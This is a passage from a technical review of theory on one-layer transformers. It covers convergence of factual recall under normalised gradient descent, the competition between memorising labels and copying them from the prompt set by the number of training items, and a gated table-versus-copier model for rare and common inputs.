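### Convergence under normalised gradient descent

Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang train the strengths, starting from zero, by normalised gradient descent. It divides the gradient by its length, so every step covers the same distance $\eta$:

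$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\eta\,\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}.$$

Raising any strength always lowers the loss. With one trigger, each step therefore adds exactly $\eta$ to $\lambda$, whatever the data. With $r$ triggers that behave alike, each strength receives $\eta/\sqrt r$ per step, and after $t$ steps

$$\lambda_q=\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt r},\qquad L\le (N-1)\,e^{-\eta t/\sqrt r}.$$

This is a linear rate in the language of optimisation, meaning that every step multiplies the bound by the same factor below one.

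The constants in the first version of the paper are inconsistent. Its theorem divides by $r$ where its proof gives $\sqrt r$, and its bound for unseen answers omits the factor. With 60 tokens, five triggers and $\eta=0.1$, an answer that occurs once takes 92 steps to reach a probability of one half, while the bound for unseen answers implies 41. The proof also requires the triggers to behave alike, although the theorem allows any distribution of prompts. If one trigger's answer usually repeats within a prompt and another's does not, the two triggers' strengths grow at different speeds.

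The linear rate comes from the normalisation. Under plain gradient descent, the steps shrink as the error shrinks, and for one trigger whose answer occurs once, the loss falls only as $1/(\eta t)$. At $\eta=0.1$, plain gradient descent takes about 2,000 steps to reduce the loss to 0.005, while normalised gradient descent takes about 95.

The guarantee for unseen answers follows from the same formula. Suppose that a test prompt contains, in place of the usual answer, a token that was neither a trigger nor an answer in training. $W_{QK}$ checks only for the trigger, and $W_V$ copies whatever it receives, so the new answer's probability is at least

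$$\frac{e^{\lambda_q}}{e^{\lambda_q}+N-1}.$$

With its fixed weights, the model could never treat one answer differently from another, so it did not have to learn this generalisation in training. The guarantee does not cover new triggers, because $W_{QK}$ has no term for them. Given a new trigger, the model would spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary.

### Adding the generic token

With noise, the theory returns to a single trigger. The best possible predictor still gives $\tau$ probability $\alpha$ and the answer $1-\alpha$, for a loss of

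$$L^*=-\alpha\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha),$$

which is 0.69 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.50 at $\alpha=0.2$ or $0.8$.

To reach this loss, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang choose

$$W_{QK}=\lambda\,E(q)\big(\tilde E(q)-E(\tau)\big)^\top,\qquad W_F=E(\tau)\big(\gamma E(q)+\tilde E(q)\big)^\top .$$

A position after the trigger scores $\lambda$ if it holds the answer. If it holds $\tau$, the two parts of $W_{QK}$ cancel and the score is zero. Attention therefore gives the answer a logit of $\lambda C$ and gives $\tau$ nothing. The feed-forward layer reads the last token's vector plus the output of attention. It adds $\gamma$ to $\tau$'s logit because the last token is $q$, and a further $\lambda C$ because attention has returned $C$ vectors marked "preceded by $q$", each with weight $\lambda$. The logits are then

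$$\xi_{\bar y}=\lambda C,\qquad \xi_\tau=\lambda C+\gamma,\qquad \xi_k=0\ \text{ for all other } k .$$

Setting $\gamma=\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ produces the right odds between $\tau$ and the answer, and a large $\lambda$ drives the probability of every other output toward zero. This works for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, whereas Chen and colleagues' second theorem only covers $\alpha$ up to about 0.38.

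In this solution $\tau$ is not strictly a distributional association, because its logit depends on what attention retrieves from the prompt. At $\alpha=0.5$, where $\gamma$ is zero, the entire logit depends on it. This is because linear attention makes the answer's logit grow with the number of times the answer occurs, so $\tau$'s logit has to grow too. Softmax attention can give the answer the same logit however often it occurs, and a feed-forward layer that reads only the last token could then supply a matching constant for $\tau$.

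The dependence on the prompt also undermines Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's remark that a best predictor for their task is also best for Chen and colleagues' task. In that task, at $\alpha=0.5$, the answer never appears after the trigger in about one prompt in seven. $C$ and all the logits are then zero, and this model gives $\tau$ a probability of 1.5 per cent, while the best prediction is 50 per cent.

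### Learning from a finite sample

Training $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ together looks easy, since the loss is convex in both. But the loss has no minimum at any finite $\lambda$, and Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang knew of no convergence rate for problems of this kind. They avoid it by counting. In a training set of $M$ prompts, they take the fraction whose next token is $\tau$ as an estimate of $\alpha$, compute $\gamma$ from it, and run normalised gradient descent on $\lambda$ alone. With probability $1-\delta$, the expected loss on new prompts after $t$ steps satisfies

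$$L\le L^*+\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{M\,\big(\min(\alpha,1-\alpha)-\varepsilon\big)}+(N-1)e^{-\eta t},\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}} .$$

The theorem in the first version has $2M$ instead of $M$ in the middle term, but its proof gives $M$. The middle term comes from estimating $\alpha$ from a sample. For 2,048 prompts, $\alpha=0.2$ and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 0.011, while the best possible loss is 0.50. On unseen answers, the model's probabilities also approach $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, with an error of order $1/\sqrt M$ once $\lambda$ is large.

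Another theorem is that, after enough steps, the answer has the highest logit from attention and $\tau$ has the highest logit from the feed-forward layer, on every prompt. At $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, this takes about 14 steps. The result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the network gave clean answers after they deleted a feed-forward layer. But the fixed weights largely determine this outcome, because this $W_F$ can output only $\tau$ and this $W_{QK}$ ignores $\tau$ wherever it follows the trigger.

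The theorem also is not evidence about which ability a model learns first. The algorithm uses counting to set the odds of the generic token before it starts to train attention, so that part of the order is built into the algorithm.

### When the query-key matrix is free

To find out whether gradient descent would discover the chosen $W_{QK}$ unaided, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang analyse a small example without noise. It has one trigger and two possible answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The trigger-answer pair occurs once, the same neutral token $\square$ always comes just before the final trigger, and all the remaining tokens are neutral filler. $W_U$ and $W_V$ stay fixed as before, while plain gradient descent trains every entry of $W_{QK}$ from zero. The matrix grows without limit, and its direction approaches that of

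$$A=\big(E(q)+\tilde E(\square)\big)\big(E(y_1)+E(y_2)+2\tilde E(q)\big)^\top .$$

The hand-built matrix is $E(q)\tilde E(q)^\top$. The angle between the two has cosine $2/\sqrt{12}\approx0.58$, so they stay about 55 degrees apart however long training continues.

The extra terms in $A$ are cues that happened to work in training. A position gets a higher attention score if it follows the trigger, but also if it holds one of the two known answers. Under $A$, a known answer after the trigger scores 6 and an unseen one scores 4. Both scores also depend on $\square$ and halve if another token replaces it.

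The published proof omits the filler tokens' contribution to the gradient, but its limit is correct. The logits here are linear in $W_{QK}$, so gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, at a small enough learning rate, tends towards the max-margin direction. For a matrix of a given size, this direction puts the correct logit furthest above the others. $A$ has that direction, and its margin is $\sqrt3$ times that of a hand-built matrix of equal size. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a similar alignment on another retrieval task, for a simplified attention model and under technical conditions. There, the max-margin solution makes attention select the match sharply.

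Having more possible answers should weaken the shortcut. With $K$ equally likely answers, the same calculation shows that the identity of a known answer contributes $1/(K+1)$ of its score, which is a third for two answers and about 1 per cent for a hundred. The reliance on $\square$ remains, because it depends on what comes before the final trigger.

A proof that fixes the structure of the weights shows that a good solution with that structure exists and that training restricted to it finds the solution. It does not show whether a model with free weights would learn the same solution. This matters most for unseen answers, where the guarantee comes almost entirely from the structure. The same reservation applies to *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), in which a one-layer transformer must infer a relation from the prompt and then retrieve the matching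 fact from its weights. The feed-forward layer that holds the facts is built by hand and frozen, which the paper's conclusion lists as part of its main limitation.

### Experiments with linear, ReLU and softmax attention

Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang trained 13 versions of the model with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, prompts of 256 tokens, five triggers and four answers. Each prompt contained the trigger-answer pair once and, in the noisy runs, the trigger-$\tau$ pair once. The filler tokens were neither triggers nor answers. They trained each version for 2,000 steps of normalised gradient descent with 512 prompts per step, and set $\alpha$ to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the noisy runs. The table covers the seven versions whose feed-forward layer also receives the output of attention.

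| Weights | Attention | Best loss without noise | Best loss with noise | Same performance on unseen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All free | Softmax | Yes | Yes | No |
| All free | Linear | Yes | Yes | No |
| All free | ReLU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only $W_{QK}$ free | Linear | Yes | Yes | No |
| All restricted | Softmax | No | No | Yes |
| All restricted | Linear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All restricted | ReLU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

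The restricted softmax model reaches the upper limit on its logits and does equally badly on known and unseen answers. With free weights, softmax reached the best loss at a learning rate of 0.5 but not at 0.1. These results are weak evidence about softmax in general. *Statistical Advantage of SoftMax Attention* (Duranthon et al., 2026) found that softmax consistently outperformed linear attention on a different retrieval task with finite data.

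No model with a free $W_{QK}$ performed as well on unseen answers as on known ones, and for the fully free models the loss on unseen answers kept growing during training. Two features of the data probably contributed. Each prompt contained just one of the four answer words, so a model could recognise the answer without checking what came before it. The unseen answers had also served as filler in training, and gradient descent lowers the scores of filler.

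In the other six versions, the feed-forward layer read only the last token. Five of them missed the best loss under noise, and Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang conclude that the additional input from attention plays an important role. The five failures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Each noisy prompt contained one pair of each kind, so attention could give $\tau$ and the answer equal logits, leaving the feed-forward layer to add $\gamma$. The sixth version, a free ReLU model, did reach the best loss.

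Three ReLU models then trained for 100 passes over a fixed set of 2,048 noisy prompts. All three did well on new prompts with familiar answers. On unseen answers, the fully restricted model was perfect, the fully free one failed, and the one with a free $W_{QK}$ was in between.

In experiments on a linear-attention model with free weights, the division of labour between attention and the feed-forward layer was incomplete. For $\alpha$ up to 0.5, attention always favoured the answer, but the feed-forward layer did not always favour $\tau$. At $\alpha=0.8$, the feed-forward layer favoured $\tau$, but attention no longer focused fully on the answer. When only $W_{QK}$ was free, the division was perfect.

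All these models used orthogonal embeddings, with 128 dimensions for 60 tokens. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*. They train a one-layer transformer with random embeddings on finite data to find an informative token in a sequence and map it to its stored partner. The model's storage capacity then depends multiplicatively on the sample size, embedding dimension and sequence length. Their formulas describe the early phase of gradient descent, so they do not extend the convergence theorem to random embeddings.

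## Memorising labels or copying them from the prompt: a race set by the number of items

The noisy recall task requires a model to use both its weights and its prompt, whereas Nguyen and Reddy gave a one-layer transformer a task that it can solve completely with either one. Once the network learns one way, little error remains to drive learning of the other. In their experiments, the number of items in the training data determined which way the network learned. They attribute this to the time memorising takes, since the network had enough capacity to memorise all the items.

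### The task

Before training, Nguyen and Reddy draw $K$ items, each a vector of 63 random numbers with a length close to 1. They give every item a label, $+1$ or $-1$, by a coin toss, and the labels never change. A prompt contains $N=100$ of these items with their labels, followed by one of the same 100 items with its label left blank. The network has to fill in the blank. ($N$ now counts the items in a prompt, whereas in the recall task it was the size of the vocabulary.)

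Because the labels follow no pattern, memorising them means storing $K$ separate facts. A network that copies labels from the prompt also correctly labels items it never saw in training.

The network's three-layer feed-forward part is 512 units wide. Training uses plain stochastic gradient descent with 128 prompts per step. With fewer than about 10,000 items, the network memorises the labels and stays at chance on new items. With many more, it copies labels from the prompt almost perfectly but can't label a familiar item that isn't in the prompt. Near 10,000 items, runs that differ only in their random initial weights end up either memorising or copying. When copying does develop, accuracy on new items stays at chance for a long time and then jumps to nearly 100 per cent.

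### Two attention parameters

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy replace the network with a much simpler model. The feed-forward part reads only the queried item $x_{N+1}$ and produces a logit $\phi(x_{N+1})$. Attention produces a second logit from the prompt's labels $\ell_j$, and the model adds the two:

$$z=\phi(x_{N+1})+w\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\ell_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\beta x_j^\top x_{N+1}}}{\sum_{k}e^{\beta x_k^\top x_{N+1}}}.$$

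The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into the probability of the label $+1$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours items that resemble the queried one, and $w$ sets the weight given to the retrieved label.

The formula assumes that memorising and copying take place in separate parts whose logits add up, and that two numbers capture everything important about how attention learns. Nguyen and Reddy postulate both, and state in their appendix that the reduced model "is not derived from the one-layer transformer model". The case for the reduced model therefore depends on how well its predictions hold for the full network.

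Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the matching item gets a score of $\beta$ and the others get scores near zero. The match receives a share $e^\beta/(e^\beta+N-1)$ of the attention. For 100 items, this share is 1 per cent at $\beta=0$, 50 per cent at $\beta=4.6$ and 99 per cent at $\beta=9.2$. With only 63 dimensions, the inner product of two different items typically has a magnitude of about 0.13, so the approximation should fail for very long prompts, though Nguyen and Reddy do not say how long. They also assume that the match occurs only once in the prompt. At $K=10{,}000$, only about 1 per cent of prompts contain a second copy.

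### How memorising slows attention

Training starts with $w$ and $\beta$ close to zero, so attention contributes a very small logit. Write $m$ for this logit, counted as positive when it favours the correct label, and $\phi^+$ for the feed-forward logit counted in the same way. Expanding the loss for small $m$ gives

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\phi^+-m}\big)\approx \ln\!\big(1+e^{-\phi^+}\big)-\sigma(-\phi^+)\,m+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\phi^+)\big(1-\sigma(-\phi^+)\big)\,m^2 .$$

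The next step is to average over prompts. The labels of the other $N-1$ items agree with the correct label as often as not, so they cancel on average and leave only the match's contribution, $we^\beta/N$. In any single prompt they do not cancel exactly, and the average of $m^2$ is about $w^2/N$. The average loss is then

$$L\approx L_{\text{ff}}-\frac{c_1}{N}\Big(e^\beta w-\frac{c_2w^2}{2}\Big),\qquad c_1=\big\langle\sigma(-\phi^+)\big\rangle,\qquad c_2=1-\frac{\langle\sigma(-\phi^+)^2\rangle}{c_1},$$

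where $L_{\text{ff}}$ is the loss of the feed-forward part alone and the angle brackets denote an average over the $K$ items. The quantity $c_1$ is the average probability that the feed-forward part gives to the wrong label. Before any memorising, both $c_1$ and $c_2$ are one half.

Differentiating with respect to $w$ and $\beta$ gives the gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^\beta-c_2w\big),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^\beta .$$

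At first, only $w$ grows. A plain average of the prompt's labels includes the correct one with weight $1/N$, so guessing the majority label is slightly better than guessing at random. Once $w$ is positive, attending more to the match lowers the loss, so $\beta$ grows too. As $e^\beta$ grows, $w$ and $\beta$ both grow faster.

Memorising slows this process by shrinking $c_1$, which multiplies both equations. When the feed-forward part gives the correct label an average probability of 90 per cent, $c_1$ is 0.1 and attention learns five times more slowly than at the start. At 99 per cent, it learns fifty times more slowly. Nguyen and Reddy say the loss has been "explained away".

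The effect is one-way at this stage. The feed-forward part memorises about as fast as it would without any attention, because neither $w$ nor $\beta$ appears in $L_{\text{ff}}$ and the factor $1/N$ keeps the attention term small.

### The time needed to start copying

The two equations have no exact solution, but a good approximation follows from dropping the term $c_2w$, which is small early on. Dividing one equation by the other then gives $dw/d\beta=1/w$. If $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at $\beta_0$, this means $w=\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}$. Substituting this into the equation for $\beta$ and integrating until $\beta$ becomes very large gives the time $\tau$ at which the network starts to copy:

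$$2\int_0^{\tau}c_1(t)\,dt=\sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

With $c_1$ and $c_2$ held at one half, the dropped term would lengthen the wait by about a tenth.

Suppose that there are too many items to memorise any of them. Then $c_1$ stays at one half, the left side is simply $\tau$, and the acquisition time is

$$t_{\text{ICL}}=\sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-\beta_0},$$

which is about 251 for $N=100$ and $\beta_0=0$. Time here is proportional to the number of training steps, and Nguyen and Reddy leave the constant of proportionality open.

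The same calculation shows why copying appears so suddenly. Starting from $\beta_0=0$, $\beta$ reaches 1 after 84 per cent of the wait, but the match then receives only 2.7 per cent of the attention, up from 1 per cent at the start. After 95 per cent of the wait it receives about 7 per cent, so nearly all of the visible improvement comes in the last few per cent of the time.

The factor $e^{-\beta_0}$ makes the acquisition time sensitive to the initial weights. With $\beta_0$ at $-0.2$, 0 and 0.2, the acquisition time is 306, 251 and 205. If $\beta_0$ follows a bell curve across runs, the acquisition times have a long tail of slow runs. For strongly negative $\beta_0$, the time grows even faster, as $e^{-2\beta_0}$.

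### The memorisation law and the threshold

When the feed-forward part can memorise, $c_1$ falls towards zero during training. The integral on the left then rises ever more slowly and may never reach the required value. Nguyen and Reddy define

$$I_K(t)=2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt',$$

and treat its limit $I_K(\infty)$ as the time needed to memorise $K$ items. It measures the total error that the feed-forward part leaves for attention to learn from over the whole of training. The network learns to copy only if

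$$t_{\text{ICL}}<I_K(\infty).$$

No existing theory predicted how this memorisation time depends on $K$, so they measured it. They trained feed-forward networks alone on between 500 and 50,000 items and found

$$I_K(\infty)\propto K^{\nu},\qquad \nu\approx0.7 .$$

Ten times as many items therefore take about five times as long to memorise. Each of the $K$ items is queried in a fraction $1/K$ of the prompts, so with ten times as many items, each is queried a tenth as often. Over five times as many prompts, the network needs about half as many queries per item to memorise them.

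At the threshold $K^*$, the memorisation time equals the acquisition time. This gives

$$K^*\propto\big(N e^{-\beta_0}\big)^{1/\nu}\approx N^{1.43}\,e^{-1.43\,\beta_0}.$$

Doubling the number of items in the prompt multiplies the threshold by $2^{1.43}$, or about 2.7. Since the threshold is near 10,000 for 100 items per prompt, it should be near 27,000 for 200 and near 3,700 for 50. A network trained on 10,000 items should therefore learn to copy with 50 items per prompt and memorise with 200. With 100, what it learns depends on its initial weights. Longer prompts favour memorising because the right item to copy is harder to pick out.

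Raising $\beta_0$ by 0.1 gives attention a small head start, which shortens the acquisition time by 9.5 per cent and lowers the threshold by about 13 per cent.

The equations may also explain why Chan and colleagues (2022) found stronger in-context learning when the query's class appeared three times in the prompt. With three matching items, the signal for attention is about three times as large, which has the same effect as making the prompt one third as long. By the formula, that would lower the threshold by a factor of nearly five. Nguyen and Reddy did not test this case.

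The exponent 0.7 was measured on one kind of network and one kind of data. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports exponents of 1.0 to 1.1 for the time at which generative transformers begin to memorise their training set. An exponent of 1 would make $K^*$ proportional to $N$, so doubling the prompt length would only double the threshold.

A single exponent may not fit every dataset size, even within one network. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), the number of presentations a classifier needs per image falls as the dataset grows, even when the labels are random, but it levels off at a minimum. For $K$ images with random labels, the fitted total is about $35K+75{,}000$ presentations. By that formula, the total grows by a factor of 3.9 from 1,000 to 10,000 images and by a factor of 8.4 from 10,000 to 100,000. If feed-forward networks behave similarly on Nguyen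 and Reddy's items, the exponent should rise towards 1 beyond the dataset sizes they measured.

### Limited capacity or different speeds

A simpler explanation of the threshold is that the network memorises as long as the items fit into its weights and learns to copy when they no longer do. In the reduced model too, if the feed-forward part can never memorise all the items, $c_1$ never reaches zero, $I_K(t)$ grows without limit, and the network always learns to copy eventually, however slowly.

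Nguyen and Reddy's network does not reach that point. Its feed-forward part, trained alone, memorises 10,000 items almost perfectly, and $I_K(\infty)$ is finite at every size they measured up to 50,000. This part has roughly 300,000 weights, and 10,000 binary labels are only 10,000 bits of information. At the threshold, the network could still have memorised all the labels, but it learned to copy before it had done so. This is convincing evidence that speed sets the threshold in this network, though Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity matters in others.

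The distinction is less sharp in principle than it looks, because whether $I_K(\infty)$ is finite depends on how fast the error falls as well as on whether it approaches zero. An error that fell as $1/t$ would approach zero, but its sum over time would grow without limit, like $\ln t$. Attention would then always get enough signal eventually, even in a network with plenty of room to memorise. The measured error falls faster than $1/t$, though a finite run can only suggest what happens later.

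Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that widening the feed-forward part of a transformer extends the range in which it memorises. A wider layer has more capacity but may also memorise faster, so either capacity or speed could explain this result. A better test changes the speed of learning while keeping the architecture fixed. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did this in a two-layer network trained on Markov chains. They found one threshold set by speed and evidence of a much higher one set by capacity.

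Wurgaft and colleagues explain the threshold differently. They compare an ideal memorising predictor with an ideal generalising one and assume that training starts biased towards whichever is simpler to describe. The memorising predictor becomes more complex with every item it stores, but it fits the training data better, and the network shifts towards it as evidence of the better fit accumulates. With three fitted parameters, the account's predictions match the outputs of transformers on a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's task with an average agreement score of 0.92. The account is good at predicting when a network will change strategy, but it does not describe how the weights change. The two accounts are compatible if complex solutions also take longest to learn.

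### When some items are much more common

So far, every item has been equally common. In natural data, a few items are very frequent and most are rare, which changes how quickly memorising reduces the error.

Suppose there are 10,000 items, each with a frequency proportional to $1/\text{rank}$ (a Zipf distribution with exponent 1). The 100 most common items then account for 53 per cent of queries. A network can memorise these quickly, but nearly half of the queries concern the other 9,900 items, each of which it seldom sees. The average error therefore stays high for a long time, and attention keeps learning. Nguyen and Reddy argue that for exponents of 1 or less, rare items dominate the loss and can keep $I_K(t)$ growing.

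With an exponent of 2, the same 100 items account for 99.4 per cent of queries. Once the network has memorised them, almost no error remains, even though they are only 1 per cent of all items. Chan and colleagues point out that with an exponent of 3, the three most common classes make up 97 per cent of the data.

This fits the experiments of 2022 and 2023, in which models both copied and memorised at an exponent of 1 but never acquired in-context learning at an exponent of 2. Nguyen and Reddy offer the argument to explain those results and did not run their own experiments with skewed data. Their equations assume a single match in the prompt, so they would need changes for skewed data. At an exponent of 1, the most common of 10,000 items would appear about ten times in every prompt of 100, so the assumption fails for the items that the network memorises first. The race also concerns the average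 error over all items, whereas later work compares the two strategies' expected errors for each input.

### Tests on the full network

Nguyen and Reddy tested their predictions on the original transformer, with all of its weights free. In the most demanding test, they varied both $N$ and $K$, located the threshold for each prompt length, and found that it grows as $N^{1.41}$, compared with a predicted exponent of 1.43. The prediction used a value of $\nu$ from separate networks without attention, rather than from a fit to this result. The method cannot justify agreement this close, because any $\nu$ between 0.65 and 0.75 rounds to 0.7, and that range gives exponents from 1.33 to 1.54. Still, the threshold clearly does not grow in simple proportion to $N$, and the result links two measurements that would otherwise seem unrelated.

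To measure the acquisition time without any memorising, they drew a new set of items at every training step. They trained about 100 networks for each prompt length and recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95 per cent. The median time grew in proportion to $N$, and the times had the long tail that the theory predicts. The median time also grew in proportion to $N$ in a two-layer transformer.

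Near the threshold, they trained about 250 networks on 9,666 items, changing only the random seed. Most networks either learned to copy fairly early or had still not done so when training stopped at about 450,000 steps. This gap arises because $I_K(t)$ rises steeply at first and then flattens out. A network whose initial weights put the required value on the steep part of the curve reaches it soon, while one whose required value lies above the plateau never does. Earlier experiments had shown that outcomes split near the threshold, so this one mainly adds evidence about timing.

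The most distinctive test involved a small change to the data. In the standard task, the numbers of $+1$ and $-1$ labels vary from prompt to prompt. Nguyen and Reddy also trained networks on prompts with exactly 50 of each. The other 99 labels then always contain 49 of the correct kind and 50 of the wrong kind, so a plain average of the prompt is zero and gives no hint. The equations become

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^\beta-1\big),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^\beta .$$

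If $w$ and $\beta$ are both zero, neither changes. From other small starting values, they grow towards copying if their sum is positive and become negative otherwise. When both are negative, the model attends less to the matching item and predicts the opposite of the other items' average label. This is slightly better than guessing on prompts with balanced labels, because the wrong label appears once more than the correct one among the other items, but it does not help on unbalanced prompts.

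The full network behaved as predicted. With about 20 seeds for each value of $K$, far fewer networks learned to copy than on the standard data, and the threshold was much higher. At 31,336 items, about three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned to copy, and some settled at an intermediate accuracy. Capacity alone doesn't explain this, since balancing the labels doesn't make the items easier to store. So in the standard task, the network reliably learns to copy partly because of an accidental hint in the data that is too weak to be much use for answering.

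### Why copying can fade

Once the network can copy, the balance between its two parts reverses. Attention now adds $w$ to the correct label's logit, and the loss is approximately

$$L\approx c_3\,e^{-w},\qquad c_3=\big\langle e^{-\phi^+}\big\rangle .$$

The factor $e^{-w}$ also multiplies the gradient of the feed-forward part, so memorising continues, but much more slowly. If nothing limits $w$, it keeps growing and the network keeps copying.

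Nguyen and Reddy obtain transience by adding an L2 penalty, $\lambda w^2/2$, on the attention parameter alone. The penalty pulls $w$ towards zero while the remaining error pushes it up:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=c_3e^{-w}-\lambda w .$$

The two forces balance when $we^w=c_3/\lambda$. As the feed-forward part slowly memorises the labels, $c_3$ falls, and so does the value of $w$ at which the forces balance. Eventually the penalty outweighs what attention still gains by copying.

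The table shows the results for $\lambda=0.001$, the penalty in their experiments with the reduced model. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that every item has the same feed-forward logit $\phi^+$. Copying then slows memorising by a factor of $\sigma(-\phi^+)/\sigma(-\phi^+-w)$, which is close to $e^w$ when $\phi^+$ is large.

| $c_3$ | Feed-forward logit $\phi^+$ | Attention logit $w$ | Slowdown of memorising |
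|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.2 | 96 times |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 27 times |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 6 times |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 2 times |

At first, attention supplies the whole answer, and memorising is about 96 times slower than it would be without copying. The slowdown shrinks as $w$ falls. Between the second and third rows, the feed-forward logit overtakes the attention logit. On a new item, the feed-forward part produces an arbitrary label with a similarly large logit, so from about this point the model often outputs that label even when attention has copied the correct one.

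In the full network, a heavier penalty on the attention layer made copying fade sooner. With too heavy a penalty, the network never learned to copy, and with too light a one, copying did not fade within the training time. The theory also predicts how the losses on the two kinds of test should be related while copying dominates:

$$L_{\text{IWL}}\approx-\tfrac12\ln L_{\text{ICL}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{ICL}}$ is the loss on new items with a match in the prompt, and $L_{\text{IWL}}$ is the loss on familiar items without one. In the second case, attention goes to the most similar item in the prompt and copies its label. That label is wrong half the time, and each error gives a loss of about $w$. If $L_{\text{ICL}}$ is 0.01, $L_{\text{IWL}}$ should be about 2.3, far worse than the 0.69 from giving each label a probability of one half. After copying has faded, the same relation should hold with the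 two losses exchanged. Runs in which copying faded followed both predictions closely, which supports the assumption that the two logits add, at least in the one-layer network.

The measured exponent of 0.7 describes memorising without competition from attention, so it doesn't directly measure how long copying lasts. In a simpler task, where a transformer predicts draws from one of many urns, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of urns.

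The regularisation account fits only part of what Singh and colleagues found in 2023. In their 12-layer model, in-context learning still faded when they applied weight decay (which steadily shrinks weights, as an L2 penalty does) only to the attention layers. Applying it to the feed-forward layers instead reduced the fading, as one would expect if weight decay slows memorising. But in-context learning also faded without any regularisation, which cannot happen in the reduced model.

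A difference in the data probably explains this. Nguyen and Reddy's prompts contain an exact copy of the queried item, so copying can reduce the loss as much as memorising can. In the 2023 experiments, the model had to match different drawings of the same character, and an imperfect match leaves some loss that memorising can remove. Increasing the number of drawings per character made in-context learning fade faster. Singh and colleagues made the drawing in the prompt identical to the queried one in their two-layer experiments of 2025, and in-context learning then persisted. Memorising can therefore replace copying either because a penalty weakens attention or because copying is less accurate on the training data.

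The 2025 experiments also limit how far the assumption of separate parts applies. The strategy of finding the stored label in the prompt replaced in-context learning but used the same second-layer attention heads with little change. Only the first layer switched, from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The two strategies competed in the first layer, but the shared second layer also helped in-context learning emerge, which two independent logits cannot reproduce.

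## Rare and common inputs in one training set

The race between the two strategies in Nguyen and Reddy's theory depends on the average error over all items. Bryan Chan and colleagues (2024) instead compare the strategies separately for each input. A model's stored answer is reliable for an input it has seen often, but the prompt is usually the better source for one it has seen only a few times. This helps explain how a single model in the 2022 experiments led by Stephanie Chan could use memory for common classes and the prompt for new ones.

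### A table, a copier and a gate

Their theoretical model is much simpler than a transformer. An example $\tilde x$ consists of $L$ inputs with their labels, followed by a query $x$, and there are $C$ possible classes. The prediction is a weighted average of two others:

$$f(\tilde x)=\alpha(\tilde x)\,g(x)+\big(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\big)\,h(\tilde x).$$

The first predictor, $g$, is a table with one row of class probabilities for every possible query. It ignores the prompt, and learning one row has no effect on the others. The second, $h$, knows nothing about particular inputs and averages the labels in the prompt:

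$$h(\tilde x)=\epsilon\mathbf 1+(1-C\epsilon)\sum_{l=1}^{L}a_l\,y_l,\qquad a_l=\frac{e^{-\lVert x_l-x\rVert_A}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x_j-x\rVert_A}} .$$

This is a simplified form of attention. The matrix $A$ defines a distance, $\lVert v\rVert_A=\sqrt{v^\top Av}$, and labels of inputs closer to the query get more weight. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every class some probability, which keeps the loss finite when the correct label is missing from the prompt.

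The gate $\alpha$, which no longer denotes a noise level, is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ for each complete prompt. Ideally, $\alpha$ would be 1 for prompts where the table has the lower expected error on new data and 0 for all others.

### Where the errors cross

The table improves with $N_x$, the number of times the input $x$ has occurred as a query. Chan and colleagues fill in its rows with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which counts how often each label occurred and adds one half to every count. Its cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

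$$\frac{C-1}{2}\,\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}+O\!\left(\frac1{N_x}\right).$$

The copier's loss does not depend on $N_x$. If $k$ of the $L$ labels in the prompt are irrelevant, meaning different from the correct one, then

$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k+(L-k)e^{2\sqrt B}}+\epsilon(C-1)\;\le\; \text{loss of } h\;\le\; -\ln\!\Big((1-\epsilon C)\frac{L-k}{L}+\epsilon\Big),$$

where $B$ limits the size of $A$ and therefore how sharply the copier can favour similar inputs.

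The paper plots these bounds for 10 classes, eight labelled inputs, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $B=1$, with the usual label correct 99.9 per cent of the time. With one irrelevant label, the copier's loss is between 0.028 and 0.142. The table's loss would be 0.010 even if it stored the exact probabilities, because the labels are noisy. The middle column below is this minimum plus the bound's leading term, without the $O(1/N_x)$ term. The last column is the estimator's expected loss on its next prediction, calculated directly.

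| Times the input was seen | Table, leading term of the bound | Table, next prediction | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.36 | 0.028 to 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.028 to 0.142 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.028 to 0.142 |

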